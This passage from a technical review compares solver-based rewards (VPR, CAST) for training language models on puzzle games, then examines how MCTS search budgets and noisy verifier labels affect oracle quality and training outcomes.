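| Average, seen | 16.6 | 44.9 | 41.9 | 44.7 | 45.4 | 62.1 |
| Average, unseen | 5.9 | 19.2 | 14.9 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 28.4 |

CAST has the highest success rate among the trained models in all six comparisons. It beats DAPO by an average of 17.4 points at seen difficulty and 9.7 at unseen difficulty. But the baselines also differ widely. GRPO, which uses no solver, beats DAPO by 21 points in Rush Hour and trails it by 20 in Minesweeper. Against the best baseline in each game, CAST's average lead falls to about 10 points at seen difficulty and 5 at unseen difficulty.

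The lead is smallest in Sokoban, where the untrained model already solves 44 percent of the easier boards. It is larger in Minesweeper and Rush Hour, where the untrained model almost never wins. This fits the prediction that rewards for individual moves help most when wins are rare, but three games are too few to establish a pattern.

Two choices may have made the baselines look weaker. The published version of DAPO discards groups in which every game earned the same reward and samples new ones, which addresses groups with no wins, but Wang and colleagues switch this feature off for every method. They also report each run's final checkpoint, and on Rush Hour the validation scores of DAPO and GSPO fall late in training. Choosing each method's best checkpoint would have narrowed the gap there.

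The training curves depend less on the choice of checkpoint. CAST reached DAPO's best validation score in 50–60% as many training steps as DAPO: 120 versus 200 in Sokoban, 200 versus 400 in Minesweeper, and 140 versus 240 in Rush Hour. CAST then continued to improve.

Harder boards remain difficult for the trained model. At seen difficulty, CAST averages 62.1 percent, above two larger commercial models that had no training on these games, Gemini 2.5 Flash (58.7) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (50.4). At unseen difficulty, CAST scores 28.4 percent, below all six commercial models tested, which scored between 31.5 and 64.0. The skills it learned from solver rewards evidently carry over only partly to larger boards or additional pieces.

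### How much weight the solver signal needs

Wang and colleagues tested the choice of α = 0.1, the weight of the solver signal, by varying it on Sokoban. With a much smaller weight, the model learned slowly and levelled off early, much like one trained on outcomes alone. With a much larger weight, its validation score rose quickly to an early peak and then declined, and the training reward became unstable.

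The decline contrasts with VPR, which improves when trained on the oracle's signal alone, but the two signals are not equivalent. CAST's includes large penalties for dead ends, while VPR's stays between −1 and +1. CAST also reuses the model's ordinary games, whereas VPR steers its games towards better positions. The ablation shows that too much weight on CAST's signal harms training, but it does not settle whether every oracle reward needs to be combined with an outcome reward.

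Wang and colleagues also removed the two steps that rescale the signal, one at a time. Without the asinh compression, the model learned most slowly and performed worst at the end of training. Without the division by the root mean square, it kept pace early on, then levelled off and declined late in training. These tests cover only Sokoban, and a weight of 0.1 may not be best for other games.

### Do the gains reach beyond games?

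Both groups also tested their game-trained models, without further training, on two text-based tasks. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the model must follow instructions such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. In WebShop, a simulated online store, it must find and buy a product that matches a description. Wang and colleagues trained a separate model on each game, then averaged the three models' success rates.

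| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.2 | 18.8 |
| GRPO | 27.2 | 17.5 |
| GSPO | 32.1 | 17.3 |
| DAPO | 30.4 | 16.6 |
| GiGPO | 30.9 | 17.9 |
| CAST | 37.9 | 22.7 |

On average, game training without a solver barely helped on these tasks, and all four baselines did slightly worse than the untrained model on WebShop. CAST improved on both tasks. Results for individual models varied widely, though. DAPO's success rate on ALFWorld was 37.3 percent after Sokoban training but 18.6 percent after Rush Hour training. DAPO also beat CAST on ALFWorld after Minesweeper training, and GSPO beat CAST on WebShop after Rush Hour training. The results table does not give the spread between runs, so it is hard to know how much of this variation is chance.

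Wang and colleagues illustrate the improvement with a request for a walnut sofa table. The untrained model bought a brown table that offered no choice of colour. The Sokoban-trained model rejected its first candidate, searched again, selected the walnut option and bought the product. They see this as consistent with the planning discipline learned in Sokoban, where a careless push can't be undone. However, this is one chosen example, and the model could also have learned something simpler, such as to keep going for more turns.

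VPR's gains on these tasks are smaller. In the first version of the paper, the untrained model succeeded in 24.2 percent of 134 ALFWorld tasks. The model trained on Minesweeper did best, with 28.6 percent after VPR and 26.2 percent after outcome training, a difference of about three tasks. On WebShop's 500 instructions, the success rate rose from 1.4 percent to at most 2.2 percent, or from seven purchases to eleven. WebShop's partial score, which also credits imperfect matches, rose more, from 27.4 to 34.3 after Sudoku training. The two papers' results can't be compared directly because their untrained models had very different WebShop success rates, 1.4 and 18.8 percent.

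Yuan and colleagues also tested their models on seven reasoning benchmarks. In the current version of the paper, the average score is 52.75 after VPR training and 51.32 after training on the same games with outcome rewards. The averages in the first version are higher, at 60.9 for the untrained model, 61.2 to 61.5 after outcome training, and 62.2 to 62.6 after VPR training.

In the first version's results, about 70 percent of the Sudoku model's small total gain comes from one benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Sudoku training with VPR raised the score on it from 43.1 to 50.2. Yuan and colleagues suggest that eliminating digits resembles eliminating wrong answers, which is plausible but untested. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, Tic-Tac-Toe training raised the score from 30.0 to 33.3, or about one question in 30. That gain is smaller than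 the standard deviation of 7.2 points across repeated runs of the untrained model. The score on MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark, fell slightly after two of the three kinds of game training.

The evidence for better play in the training games is much stronger than the evidence for better reasoning in general. CAST's results on ALFWorld and WebShop are the best sign of broader benefits, because solver-trained models improved there while models trained on the same games without a solver did not.

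### Would copying the oracle work as well?

Oracle rewards give a model earlier feedback than outcome rewards do, and they also give it information from a solver that outcome rewards don't contain. GiGPO and the play-out baseline help to separate these two effects, because both give credit to individual moves without a solver. GiGPO's average at seen difficulty was only half a point above GRPO's, and the play-out reward did worse than the outcome reward in Sudoku. Most of the benefit of oracle rewards therefore appears to come from the solver's information.

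If so, simply training the model to imitate the oracle's moves might work just as well. Yuan and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, VPR's update has the same gradient as imitating the sampled moves that the oracle approves. Wang and colleagues likewise interpret CAST as a form of distillation, in which a student model learns a teacher's preferences. But neither paper includes a model trained by plain imitation of the oracle, so the experiments support using an oracle but don't show that rewards are the best way to use it.

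Two chess studies come closer to this missing comparison, but neither tests rewards for each move against a reward given only for winning the game. *VAM* (2026) trains models with rewards from the chess engine Stockfish and includes a baseline trained by supervised fine-tuning on selected samples. It tries three versions of the reward, based on the chance of winning, the expected score (with a draw worth half a win), and the move's rank. All three score single moves, as do both rewards used by Hwang and colleagues.

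Whether larger models would benefit as much is also an open question. Both VPR and CAST use models with about 4 billion parameters, and most of these models lose nearly every game before training. The scaling argument predicts a smaller benefit for a model that already gets most steps right. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, solved 82.5 percent of the easier Sokoban boards without any training on them, more than the 4-billion-parameter model solved after training with CAST. Neither group trained a model that strong.

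Neither paper has a known independent replication, although Yuan and colleagues have released their code, training scripts and trained models. CAST, from a separate group, reaches a similar conclusion with a different reward, different baselines and partly different games. This makes it less likely that the advantage depends on one team's software, but it does not confirm the size of VPR's gains.

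## How does the search budget determine the quality of the oracle?

Breadth-first search can solve a small Sokoban board exactly. In larger games, the oracle is often Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which estimates how good each move is by simulating many continuations. The simulation budget N is the maximum number of continuations it simulates before returning its estimates. Yuan and colleagues used MCTS with a default of N = 10,000 as their Tic-Tac-Toe oracle. A larger budget usually gives better estimates, but each further improvement takes more simulations than the last, and some errors remain at any practical budget.

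### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Play Games?*, trace MCTS to two papers from 2006, one by Kocsis and Szepesvári and one by Coulom. The search builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Selection: starting at the root, follow moves already in the tree until reaching its edge.
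2. Expansion: add a new position to the tree.
3. Simulation: play random moves from the new position until the game ends.
4. Backing up: record the result at every position on the path back to the root.

After N simulations, every move a that the search has tried in position s has a visit count n(s, a) and an average result Q(s, a). The selection step has to balance moves that have done well so far against moves the search has barely tried. Kocsis and Szepesvári's rule, UCT (Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees), picks the move with the highest value of

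$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln n(s)}{n(s,a)}}$$

where n(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through the position and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c = 1 and the search has run 100 simulations. A move with an average of 0.10 over 40 visits scores 0.10 + 0.34 = 0.44. A move with an average of −0.20 over three visits scores −0.20 + 1.24 = 1.04, so the search tries that one next. In a two-player game, the search applies the rule from the point of view of whoever is to move.

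Because of its tree, MCTS does more than average the results of random games. As visits accumulate, both sides increasingly choose replies that have worked before, and only the end of each simulation remains random. The average result for each move therefore shifts from its value under random play towards its value under good play.

### Nine equal openings in Tic-Tac-Toe

If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, all nine Tic-Tac-Toe openings have a true value of 0, because each leads to a draw under perfect play. The table below shows how the sampling error would shrink with more simulations if the search divided them evenly among the openings. The last column assumes nine equally good moves with normally distributed errors of the size shown.

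| Budget N | Visits per opening | Largest standard error | Average overestimate of the top-scoring move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 111 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 1,111 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

A result between −1 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 1, so the standard error of an average over n independent simulated games is at most 1/√n. Halving the error takes four times as many games.

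UCT gives most of its simulations to the move that looks best. Suppose c = 1, N = 10,000, and one opening consistently looks 0.3 better than the other eight. UCT then gives the leader about 9,300 visits and each of the others about 84. Compared with an even split, the leader's standard error falls to about 0.01 and the others' rises to about 0.11. This is a sensible way to find a single good move, but it leaves poor estimates for the moves a weak player is likely to choose. These standard errors are only rough, because the averages include results from the early, more random part of the search.

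An exact verifier would reward all nine openings in Tic-Tac-Toe. The verifier that Yuan and colleagues used will almost always reward one and give the other eight 0, because noisy estimates rarely tie. If a model chose its openings at random, the two verifiers would disagree on about 89 percent of them. A larger search budget would not fix this disagreement, because it brings the nine estimates closer together without making them equal.

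Chance partly determines which opening gets the reward, but random play also systematically favours some moves. If both players move at random after the opening, the first player's average result is 0.50 for the centre, 0.34 for a corner and 0.20 for an edge. A search that has not yet replaced enough random moves with good ones therefore tends to pick the centre.

It would help if the verifier accepted every move whose estimate is within some tolerance of the best one, say 0.5. This works in Tic-Tac-Toe because unequal true values differ by at least 1, so once the estimates have settled, the verifier accepts every drawing move and no losing one. In chess or Go, engines return win probabilities that can differ by any amount, so a tolerance wide enough to cover the noise will also let in some slightly worse moves.

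AlphaZero's search chooses its move by visit count instead of average value. The two usually agree, because UCT and similar rules keep returning to moves with high averages, but they can differ when the budget runs out early. For example, a move with two lucky wins in two visits has a perfect average of 1, so choosing by value selects it even though it might not hold up over the many more simulations it would need to lead in visits. Visit counts lag, though, so if the search finds late that a neglected move is best, a move explored earlier may still have more visits. If nine moves are equally good, neither method identifies all nine, because both normally produce a single move.

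Rewarding only one good move out of nine withholds credit from the other eight, and a small search budget can also lead the oracle to reward a losing move. If the first player opens in the centre, a corner reply draws and an edge reply loses, so their true values for the second player are 0 and −1. Under random play, their average results are −0.43 and −0.57. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.14 because a random opponent seldom finds the winning sequence. If a search with N = 100 averaged random games over the eight replies, a losing edge would have the highest average roughly one time in five. With N = 1,000, this would happen about 2 percent of the time. UCT can do better because it gradually finds the first player's winning reply as it builds its tree, but it needs enough visits to do so.

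### Errors in the evaluation

Tic-Tac-Toe games last at most nine moves, so the search can play each simulation to the end. Random chess games are long and their results are weak evidence about a position, so programs often stop a simulation early and use an evaluator to estimate who is winning. Some also save time by considering only moves that look plausible.

Guo and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error for a search in which a language model does both jobs. If Ṽ is the search's estimate of the root position and V* its true value, then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

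$$|\tilde V - V^*| \;\lesssim\; \frac{|\tilde A|}{\sqrt{N}} + \epsilon_{\text{pruner}} + \epsilon_{\text{critic}}$$

Here |Ã| is the number of moves the search considers in each position. The first term shrinks as the budget grows, and the second measures the harm from pruning good moves. If the pruner removes the best move, the search can't find it however many simulations it runs.

The third term is the evaluator's largest error multiplied by γ^H, where H is the depth at which the search stops and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and a depth of 10, about 90 percent of the evaluator's error remains. A deeper search would reduce this term, but more simulations at the same depth would not. The formula gives an upper limit on the error, so an actual search may have a much smaller error.

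The proof also replaces the logarithm in UCT's exploration bonus with a power of the visit count, making the bonus proportional to n(s)^{1/4}/√n(s, a). Guo and colleagues point out that the logarithmic version relies on average results settling faster than they are likely to in a tree whose deeper choices keep changing. After 10,000 simulations, n(s)^{1/4} is 10, while the square root of the logarithm is about 3, so the modified search keeps returning to neglected moves for longer.

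In full chess games against the three lowest levels of Stockfish, a plain MCTS player with 100,000 simulations lost every game, whether it played simulations out to the end or stopped them at depth 10 and counted the pieces. With GPT-4 proposing moves and helping to evaluate positions, 50 simulations scored 0.78, 0.73 and 0.47 against the three levels, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Better proposals and evaluations therefore produced stronger play with 1/2,000 as many simulations, although each simulation took much more computation.

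### Short forced losses

Sampling is particularly bad at detecting a loss that depends on one precise reply. Suppose a chess move allows 30 replies, of which 29 leave the player with a value of 0.5 and one leads to a forced checkmate, worth −1. The move's true value is −1, but the average over all replies is 0.45, so the move looks almost as good as a safe one. UCT eventually concentrates on the winning reply, but only after visiting it often enough to find the checkmate. If the checkmate takes several exact moves, random continuations will usually miss it, and the reply may look poor for a long time.

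In 2010, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman called such positions search traps. They argued that traps are common in chess and help explain why UCT did much better in Go than in chess.

Results from chess puzzles show how many simulations it can take to find a forced checkmate. In each puzzle, the player had to deliver checkmate within a fixed number of moves, and Guo and colleagues tested 100 highly rated puzzles for each move limit. The figures are percentages of puzzles solved. The last column shows a search in which GPT-3.5 proposed the moves.

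| Moves to checkmate | Plain MCTS, N = 50 | Plain MCTS, N = 10,000 | With proposed moves, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 33 | 74 |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 67 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 19 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 37 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 43 |

In these puzzles, the attacker has to find the checkmate, whereas avoiding a trap requires the defender to see it in advance. But a search that misses a checkmate on the attacker's turn is unlikely to find it one move earlier, so as an oracle it could reward the move that allows the checkmate.

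A traditional chess engine is less vulnerable because it systematically examines replies to a given depth. A checkmate in three takes five turns, counting both players, and with 30 legal moves at each turn there are about 24 million possible lines. Alpha-beta pruning skips lines that cannot affect the result, and in the best case it can determine whether there is a forced mate after examining about 28,000. That is less than three times the budget plain MCTS used to solve a third of the three-move puzzles.

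### When a larger search does worse

A larger search budget can even reduce accuracy. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) applies AlphaZero's tree search to written reasoning. Each action is a sentence generated by a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter language model, and a second network estimates how likely the partial solution is to end in a correct answer. The paper tests the search on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and Game24, where the task is to make 24 from given numbers. ReSCALE is the paper's modified version of the search. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

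| Budget | GSM8K, AlphaZero | GSM8K, ReSCALE | Game24, AlphaZero | Game24, ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 71.6 |
| Medium | 56.7 | 57.9 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| Large | 53.6 | 58.4 | 82.9 | 85.3 |

On GSM8K, the standard search lost about 3 points between the medium and large budgets, several times the spread of 0.7 to 0.9 points between configurations. Its final accuracy was almost the same as the 53.4 percent achieved by generating 32 answers and choosing the one the value network rated highest. On Game24, it lost only 1.4 points, close to the spread of about 1 point. The larger budgets also used wider and deeper trees, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of simulations.

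Ugadiarov and colleagues found that in trees that led to wrong answers, the search had concentrated on a few actions. This imbalance grew with the budget, and because the search then chose the most visited action, it kept the one it had favoured early on. ReSCALE uses the same language model and value network and changes only how the search distributes its simulations and chooses an action. Its accuracy rose with each increase in the budget, which suggests that the networks alone did not cause the decline.

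These experiments used search to answer questions and did not train a model against its output, but an oracle built this way could have the same fault. A similar problem arises when one language model proposes all the branches. Zhu, Tang and Yue (2026) observe in *SYMPHONY* that repeated calls to the same model tend to produce nearly identical proposals, so much of the budget goes to re-exploring the same idea. They use several different models to propose actions and report more distinct branches at each position.

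### Getting more from a small budget

UCT comes from the study of slot-machine problems, in which a gambler wants to lose as little as possible over all the pulls. For an oracle, only the final answer matters, so poor results during its simulations do no harm. *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025) therefore recommends minimising simple regret, the gap in value between the best move and the move the search finally selects.

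Sequential Halving concentrates the search budget on the strongest candidates. It gives each candidate the same number of simulations, drops the worse half, and repeats with those that remain. Ugadiarov and colleagues illustrate it with eight candidates and a budget of N = 24 simulations. Each candidate gets one simulation, the best four get two more each, and the best two get another four each. The two finalists end up with seven simulations each, compared with three under an even split, so the largest possible standard error in the final comparison falls from 0.58 to 0.38. In an ablation on GSM8K, removing Sequential Halving lowered ReSCALE's accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, more than any other change tested.

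ReSCALE adapts Gumbel AlphaZero, an algorithm designed for small search budgets and introduced in *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022). Standard AlphaZero trains its network to match the search's visit counts. If the search has 16 simulations and the position has 200 legal moves, most moves get no visits, and training shifts probability away from them even if some are better than the moves the search tried. Danihelka and colleagues warn that the network can then fail to improve.

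Gumbel AlphaZero first adds random noise g(a), drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of the probability π(a) that the network gives each move. It keeps the k moves with the highest totals and divides the simulations among them by Sequential Halving. If the candidates' values q(a) are known, the final choice is the candidate with the highest

$$g(a) + \log \pi(a) + \sigma(q(a))$$

where σ is an increasing function. With this type of noise, the candidate with the highest g(a) + log π(a) is a random draw from the network's own policy. Another candidate can overtake it only by having a higher value. The final choice is therefore never worse than that random draw, so on average it is at least as good as a move from the network alone. This holds even with k = 2.

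*Unitary Synthesis of Clifford+T Circuits with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the guarantee depends on accurate values for the candidate moves. A few simulations may not provide them, and a search trap can mislead this method too. The guarantee is also only relative to the network that guides the search, so the chosen move may still be far from the best one. Even so, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a provable improvement as unusual among MCTS variants.

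A small search also leaves most moves without an estimate, which matters if the verifier has to grade whatever move the language model makes. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) explains that Gumbel AlphaZero, during training, uses the search's estimates for visited moves and fills in the others with the value network. A verifier could do the same, but its grades for unvisited moves would not be based on any lookahead.

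More simulations still help Gumbel searches. *MiniZero* (2023) proposes starting training with very few simulations and increasing the number later without raising the total compute. In one example, the first part of training uses 2 simulations per move and the last 10 of 300 rounds use 200, for an average of 16.

### Exact solvers

An exact solver has no sampling error. Once breadth-first search has finished, running it longer would not change the answer, but large puzzles can exhaust the search budget first. In a game with four moves per turn, each extra turn of depth can multiply the number of continuations by four, although many lead back to positions the search has already seen. A search that runs out of budget before finding a solution returns no answer, whereas MCTS always returns some estimate. This makes the exact solver's failures easier to notice, provided the program does not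 treat an unfinished search as proof that the puzzle is unsolvable.

Tic-Tac-Toe is small enough to solve. Each of its nine cells is empty, X or O, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 boards, and many of those cannot occur in a game. Finding the value of every board takes about as much computation as one 10,000-simulation search from the empty board, and the resulting table would identify every tie correctly. MCTS is useful here mainly as a test, because researchers can vary its quality by changing N.

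Wang and colleagues use an exact table of this kind for Rush Hour. Before training, their program works backwards from all the solved boards and records the distance to a solution for every arrangement it reaches. Each query during training then needs only a lookup. Their Minesweeper solver calculates exact mine probabilities, which contain no sampling error either.

Their Sokoban solver uses weighted A*, which multiplies its estimate of the remaining distance by a constant to find a solution faster. If the constant is above 1, the solution may be up to that many times as long as the shortest one. The cost-to-go can then be slightly too high, and the difference between two such values can make a good move look wasteful. Weighted A* gives exact distances only when the constant is 1 and the estimate never exceeds the true distance.

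### What the oracle costs

The Sokoban verifier of Yuan and colleagues takes 98 milliseconds per move, while their verifiers for Sudoku and Minesweeper take less than 1 millisecond. Checking a Sudoku move is fast because the program can solve each puzzle once and then only has to compare digits. The 5-by-5 Minesweeper boards in the first version of their paper have five mines, so there are at most 53,130 possible layouts before the first reveal, and each number the player uncovers rules out more of them.

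Wang and colleagues measured how much of the training time the solver used. Solver queries took 8.4 percent of the time the game program needed to process a move, but the game program took only about 0.1 percent of the time needed to play a game. The language model's text generation took almost all the rest. Playing games took 60.7 percent of a training step, and updating the model took most of the remainder. Overall, the solver used 0.007 percent of training time, or about six seconds per day of training.

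The compute an MCTS oracle needs grows in proportion to N. Random simulations of a small board game need little, so even N = 10,000 may take little compute compared with generating a page of reasoning. Simulations need far more when each one uses a neural network, especially when a language model proposes the moves. Guo and colleagues sample 20 suggestions from a language model for each position. At the large budget, Ugadiarov and colleagues' search generated 16,000 to 18,000 tokens per GSM8K problem, about as many as the longest single response Wang and colleagues allow in training. With an oracle like that, a researcher would have to weigh each increase in N against training on more games.

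## What does a model learn from a weak oracle?

A weak oracle can leave a model playing worse than it did before training, as happened in a Tic-Tac-Toe experiment by Yuan and colleagues when the search behind the reward ran only 100 simulations. Other imperfect oracles were far less harmful. In Sokoban, a model still improved when the researchers corrupted 40 percent of its reward labels, and in Rush Hour a learned network replaced the exact solver with little loss in performance. The most likely reason is that some errors only add noise to the reward, while others consistently favour bad moves.

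### Three search budgets in Tic-Tac-Toe

In the first version of their paper, Yuan and colleagues trained the same model against the Tic-Tac-Toe tree search with three simulation budgets, N = 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The table shows the average return per game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss) and the average score on seven reasoning benchmarks.

| Oracle used in training | Return, moving first | Return, moving second | Reasoning average |
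|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | −0.31 | −0.35 | 60.92 |
| N = 100 | −0.48 | −0.52 | 58.48 |
| N = 1,000 | −0.13 | −0.15 | 61.86 |
| N = 10,000 | −0.09 | −0.11 | 62.16 |

Training with a search budget of N = 100 lowered the model's return by 0.17, whether it moved first or second. If the model never won a game, it would have gone from losing about a third of its games to about half. With N = 1,000, its return rose by 0.18 moving first and 0.20 moving second, more than 80 percent of the gain with N = 10,000. Raising N from 1,000 to 10,000 added only 0.04, about the size of the spread between repeated evaluations.

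The N = 1,000 oracle also did slightly better than a reward given only for winning, which gave returns of −0.18 and −0.21. The N = 100 oracle did worse than that reward. The oracle changed from harmful to useful somewhere between 100 and 1,000 simulations, but three budgets are too few to show where the change happens or whether it is sudden.

The reasoning scores follow the same order. The loss of 2.4 points at N = 100 is larger than any average gain from game training in that version of the paper, so the weak oracle seems to have damaged the model's reasoning as well as its Tic-Tac-Toe play.

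Yuan and colleagues do not report how often the oracle was wrong at any of the three budgets, so the experiment shows how the model's play varied with the number of simulations, but not what kind of oracle error harmed it. The drop of 0.17 is several times the evaluation spread, but a second training run with N = 100 might still give a different result.

### Random label flips in Sokoban

The current version of the paper replaces this test with one in which the researchers set the error rate. The training program takes the exact Sokoban oracle's labels and flips the label of each legal candidate move with a fixed probability. When a label is flipped, a best move earns 0 and any other legal move earns +1. Illegal moves still earn −1.

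| Training | Sokoban boards solved (percent) |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.2 |
| Exact labels | 28.4 |
| 20 percent of labels flipped | 14.6 |
| 40 percent of labels flipped | 16.8 |

Flipping labels removed at least half of the improvement, but both corrupted runs still ended well above the untrained model. They also ended above the 12.2 percent the model reached when rewarded only for winning, although the 20-percent run's lead is small enough to be due to chance.

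The higher score at 40 percent is probably chance too. The two corrupted runs differ by 2.2 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 2.3 points, since each figure comes from 500 games. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the verifier's reliability matters, but note that performance does not fall steadily as the corruption rate rises.

Besides weakening the reward signal, flipped labels probably harm training in a second way. If the corrupted scores also decide which of the four candidate moves is played, the model sees worse positions. For a model that picks a best move 30 percent of the time, the chance that the game continues with a best move falls from 76 percent with exact labels to 55 percent with 20 percent of labels flipped, and to 38 percent with 40 percent flipped.

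### A learned network in place of the Rush Hour solver

Wang and colleagues tested a more realistic kind of imperfect oracle by replacing CAST's exact distance table for Rush Hour with a small neural network that estimates a board's value.

The network first learned by reinforcement learning on 8,000 training puzzles, over 3 million steps, with a reward for solving the puzzle and a penalty of 0.01 per move. Two further stages trained it to match its own estimates after looking one move ahead. The second of these stages also lowered a board's value by 0.05 for every occupied cell between the red car and the exit. At no point did the network train on the solver's distances. Writing V(s) for the network's value of board s, CAST then scored each move as

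$$2\,[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)]$$

The language model trained this way closely tracked the one trained with the exact solver. Its final validation success was only slightly lower, and higher than that of all the baselines trained without a solver. Wang and colleagues show these results as curves and do not report how often the network ranked moves wrongly, although they could have calculated this from their exact table. The network may have been nearly perfect on these boards, in which case the test provides little evidence about weak oracles.

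The set-up would also have limited the harm from the network's errors. CAST keeps the reward for winning and gives the solver signal a weight of only 0.1, whereas the Tic-Tac-Toe model had no other reward to correct a bad oracle. Because the score is the difference between two values, an error that affects neighbouring boards equally cancels out. Any slide in Rush Hour can also be reversed, so a move that the network overrates wastes time but cannot make the puzzle unsolvable, while one bad move in Tic-Tac-Toe can lose the game.

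### A bound on the error in the gradient

Yuan and colleagues prove a limit on how far an approximate verifier can distort the policy gradient, the direction in which training changes the model. The limit depends on the disagreement rate, which is the share of the model's position-action pairs on which the approximate verifier differs from an exact one.

The proof assumes a fixed distribution of positions and verifiers that return only 0 or 1. Let V* be the exact verifier and V̂ the approximate one. The policy gradient for a verifier is the average of its score multiplied by ∇ log π(a|s), the direction that makes the chosen action more probable. Subtracting the gradient for the exact verifier, g*, from the gradient for the approximate one, ĝ, gives

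$$\hat g - g^* = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat V(s,a) - V^*(s,a))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

The difference between the two scores is 0 where the verifiers agree and ±1 where they disagree, so only the disagreements contribute. If the length of ∇ log π is never more than G, each disagreement contributes at most G. With a disagreement rate of ε, the total is therefore at most

$$\lVert \hat g - g^* \rVert \le G\,\varepsilon$$

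The bound guarantees that a nearly perfect verifier gives a nearly correct gradient, but it can't predict how well the trained model will play, and Yuan and colleagues explicitly don't claim that it can. One reason is that the bound counts all disagreements equally. When a search oracle rewards only one of the nine equally good Tic-Tac-Toe openings, the disagreement rate is high, but the distorted gradient only pushes the model from some good openings towards another. Rewarding a losing move in a few critical positions would produce a much lower disagreement rate and much worse play.

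The bound also applies only to a single moment in training. The disagreement rate depends on which moves the model chooses, so it changes as the model learns, and it may rise if the model starts to favour moves that the oracle misjudges. The proof does not cover clipping, normalisation or the changing mix of positions either.

### The direction of the push

A position with just two actions, one good and one bad, shows what the disagreement rate leaves out. Let p be the probability that the model chooses the good action, and let a single parameter θ set p through the logistic function, so that dp/dθ = p(1 − p). The true positive rate, TPR, is the chance that the verifier rewards the good action. The false positive rate, FPR, is the chance that it rewards the bad one. The expected reward is

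$$R = p\,\text{TPR} + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}$$

and its derivative is

$$\frac{dR}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

The factor p(1 − p) is never negative, so the direction of training depends on the sign of TPR − FPR. If the good action is rewarded more often than the bad one, training makes the good action more probable. If it is rewarded less often, training makes the model worse. If the two rates are equal, the reward contains no information about which action is better.

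A perfect verifier has a difference of 1 between its true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). Flipping 20 percent of the labels gives a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, so the difference falls to 0.6. Flipping 40 percent reduces it to 0.2. In both cases training still favours the good action, but more weakly, which fits the Sokoban result. With small updates and no normalisation, the model would need about 1.7 times as many updates at 20 percent, and five times as many at 40 percent, to make the same progress as with a perfect verifier. A run of fixed length would therefore end at an earlier point on the learning curve.

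The theory does not fit the Sokoban numbers closely. It predicts that the run with 20 percent flips will clearly beat the run with 40 percent, but the measured scores do not show this. Sokoban usually offers more than two moves, and each corrupted score comes from a single trained model.

Two oracles with the same error rate can have very different effects on what a model learns. Suppose an oracle labels both actions correctly in 60 percent of positions and always swaps the labels in the other 40 percent. Its error rate is 40 percent, the same as with random flips, but in the affected positions the TPR is 0, the FPR is 1, and the difference is −1. A model that learned each position separately would end up choosing the bad action in those positions, whereas with random flips and enough training it would choose the good action everywhere.

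### Thresholds in theory and experiment

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend this argument to GRPO. They call the difference J = TPR − FPR, a quantity that statisticians know as Youden's index. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so the gap between the average advantage of a good response and that of a bad one becomes J/σ. In their model, the probability p of a good response changes as

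$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. The threshold is still J = 0. Above it, the model eventually reaches perfect accuracy, and noise only affects how long this takes. Below it, accuracy falls to zero.

Dividing by σ makes label noise more harmful when success is rare. Suppose 5 percent of responses are good. With exact labels, σ is 0.22. Flipping 20 percent of the labels raises σ to 0.42, because most of the positive rewards are then false. The gap in advantage between good and bad responses shrinks to 31 percent of its clean size, instead of the 60 percent that J alone would give. Flipping 40 percent of the labels shrinks the gap to 9 percent.

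Noise also makes the last mistakes disappear more slowly. With exact labels, the model's remaining error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of updates, so cutting it tenfold takes about three times as many updates. If the verifier sometimes rejects good responses, the error shrinks only as 1/t, and the same improvement takes ten times as many updates. A model trained with the noisy verifier may in theory reach the same error eventually, but still be far from it when the computing budget runs out.

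Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python programming tasks with artificial noise in the rewards. Validation accuracy rose when J was above about zero and fell when it was below. But not all the noisy runs matched the run with clean rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports scores from this experiment of 20.8 with clean rewards and 14.6 to 16.0 at J = 0.3. The run that scored 14.6 had a larger share of false positives in its noise, and J alone cannot explain the difference.

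Other tests in the survey show how much the damage varies for similar amounts of noise:

- Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40 percent of mathematics questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on the MATH-500 benchmark, against 75.9 percent with clean rewards. At 50 percent, where J is zero, it learned nothing.
- In the same study, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed with only 30 percent of rewards flipped, although J was still 0.4.
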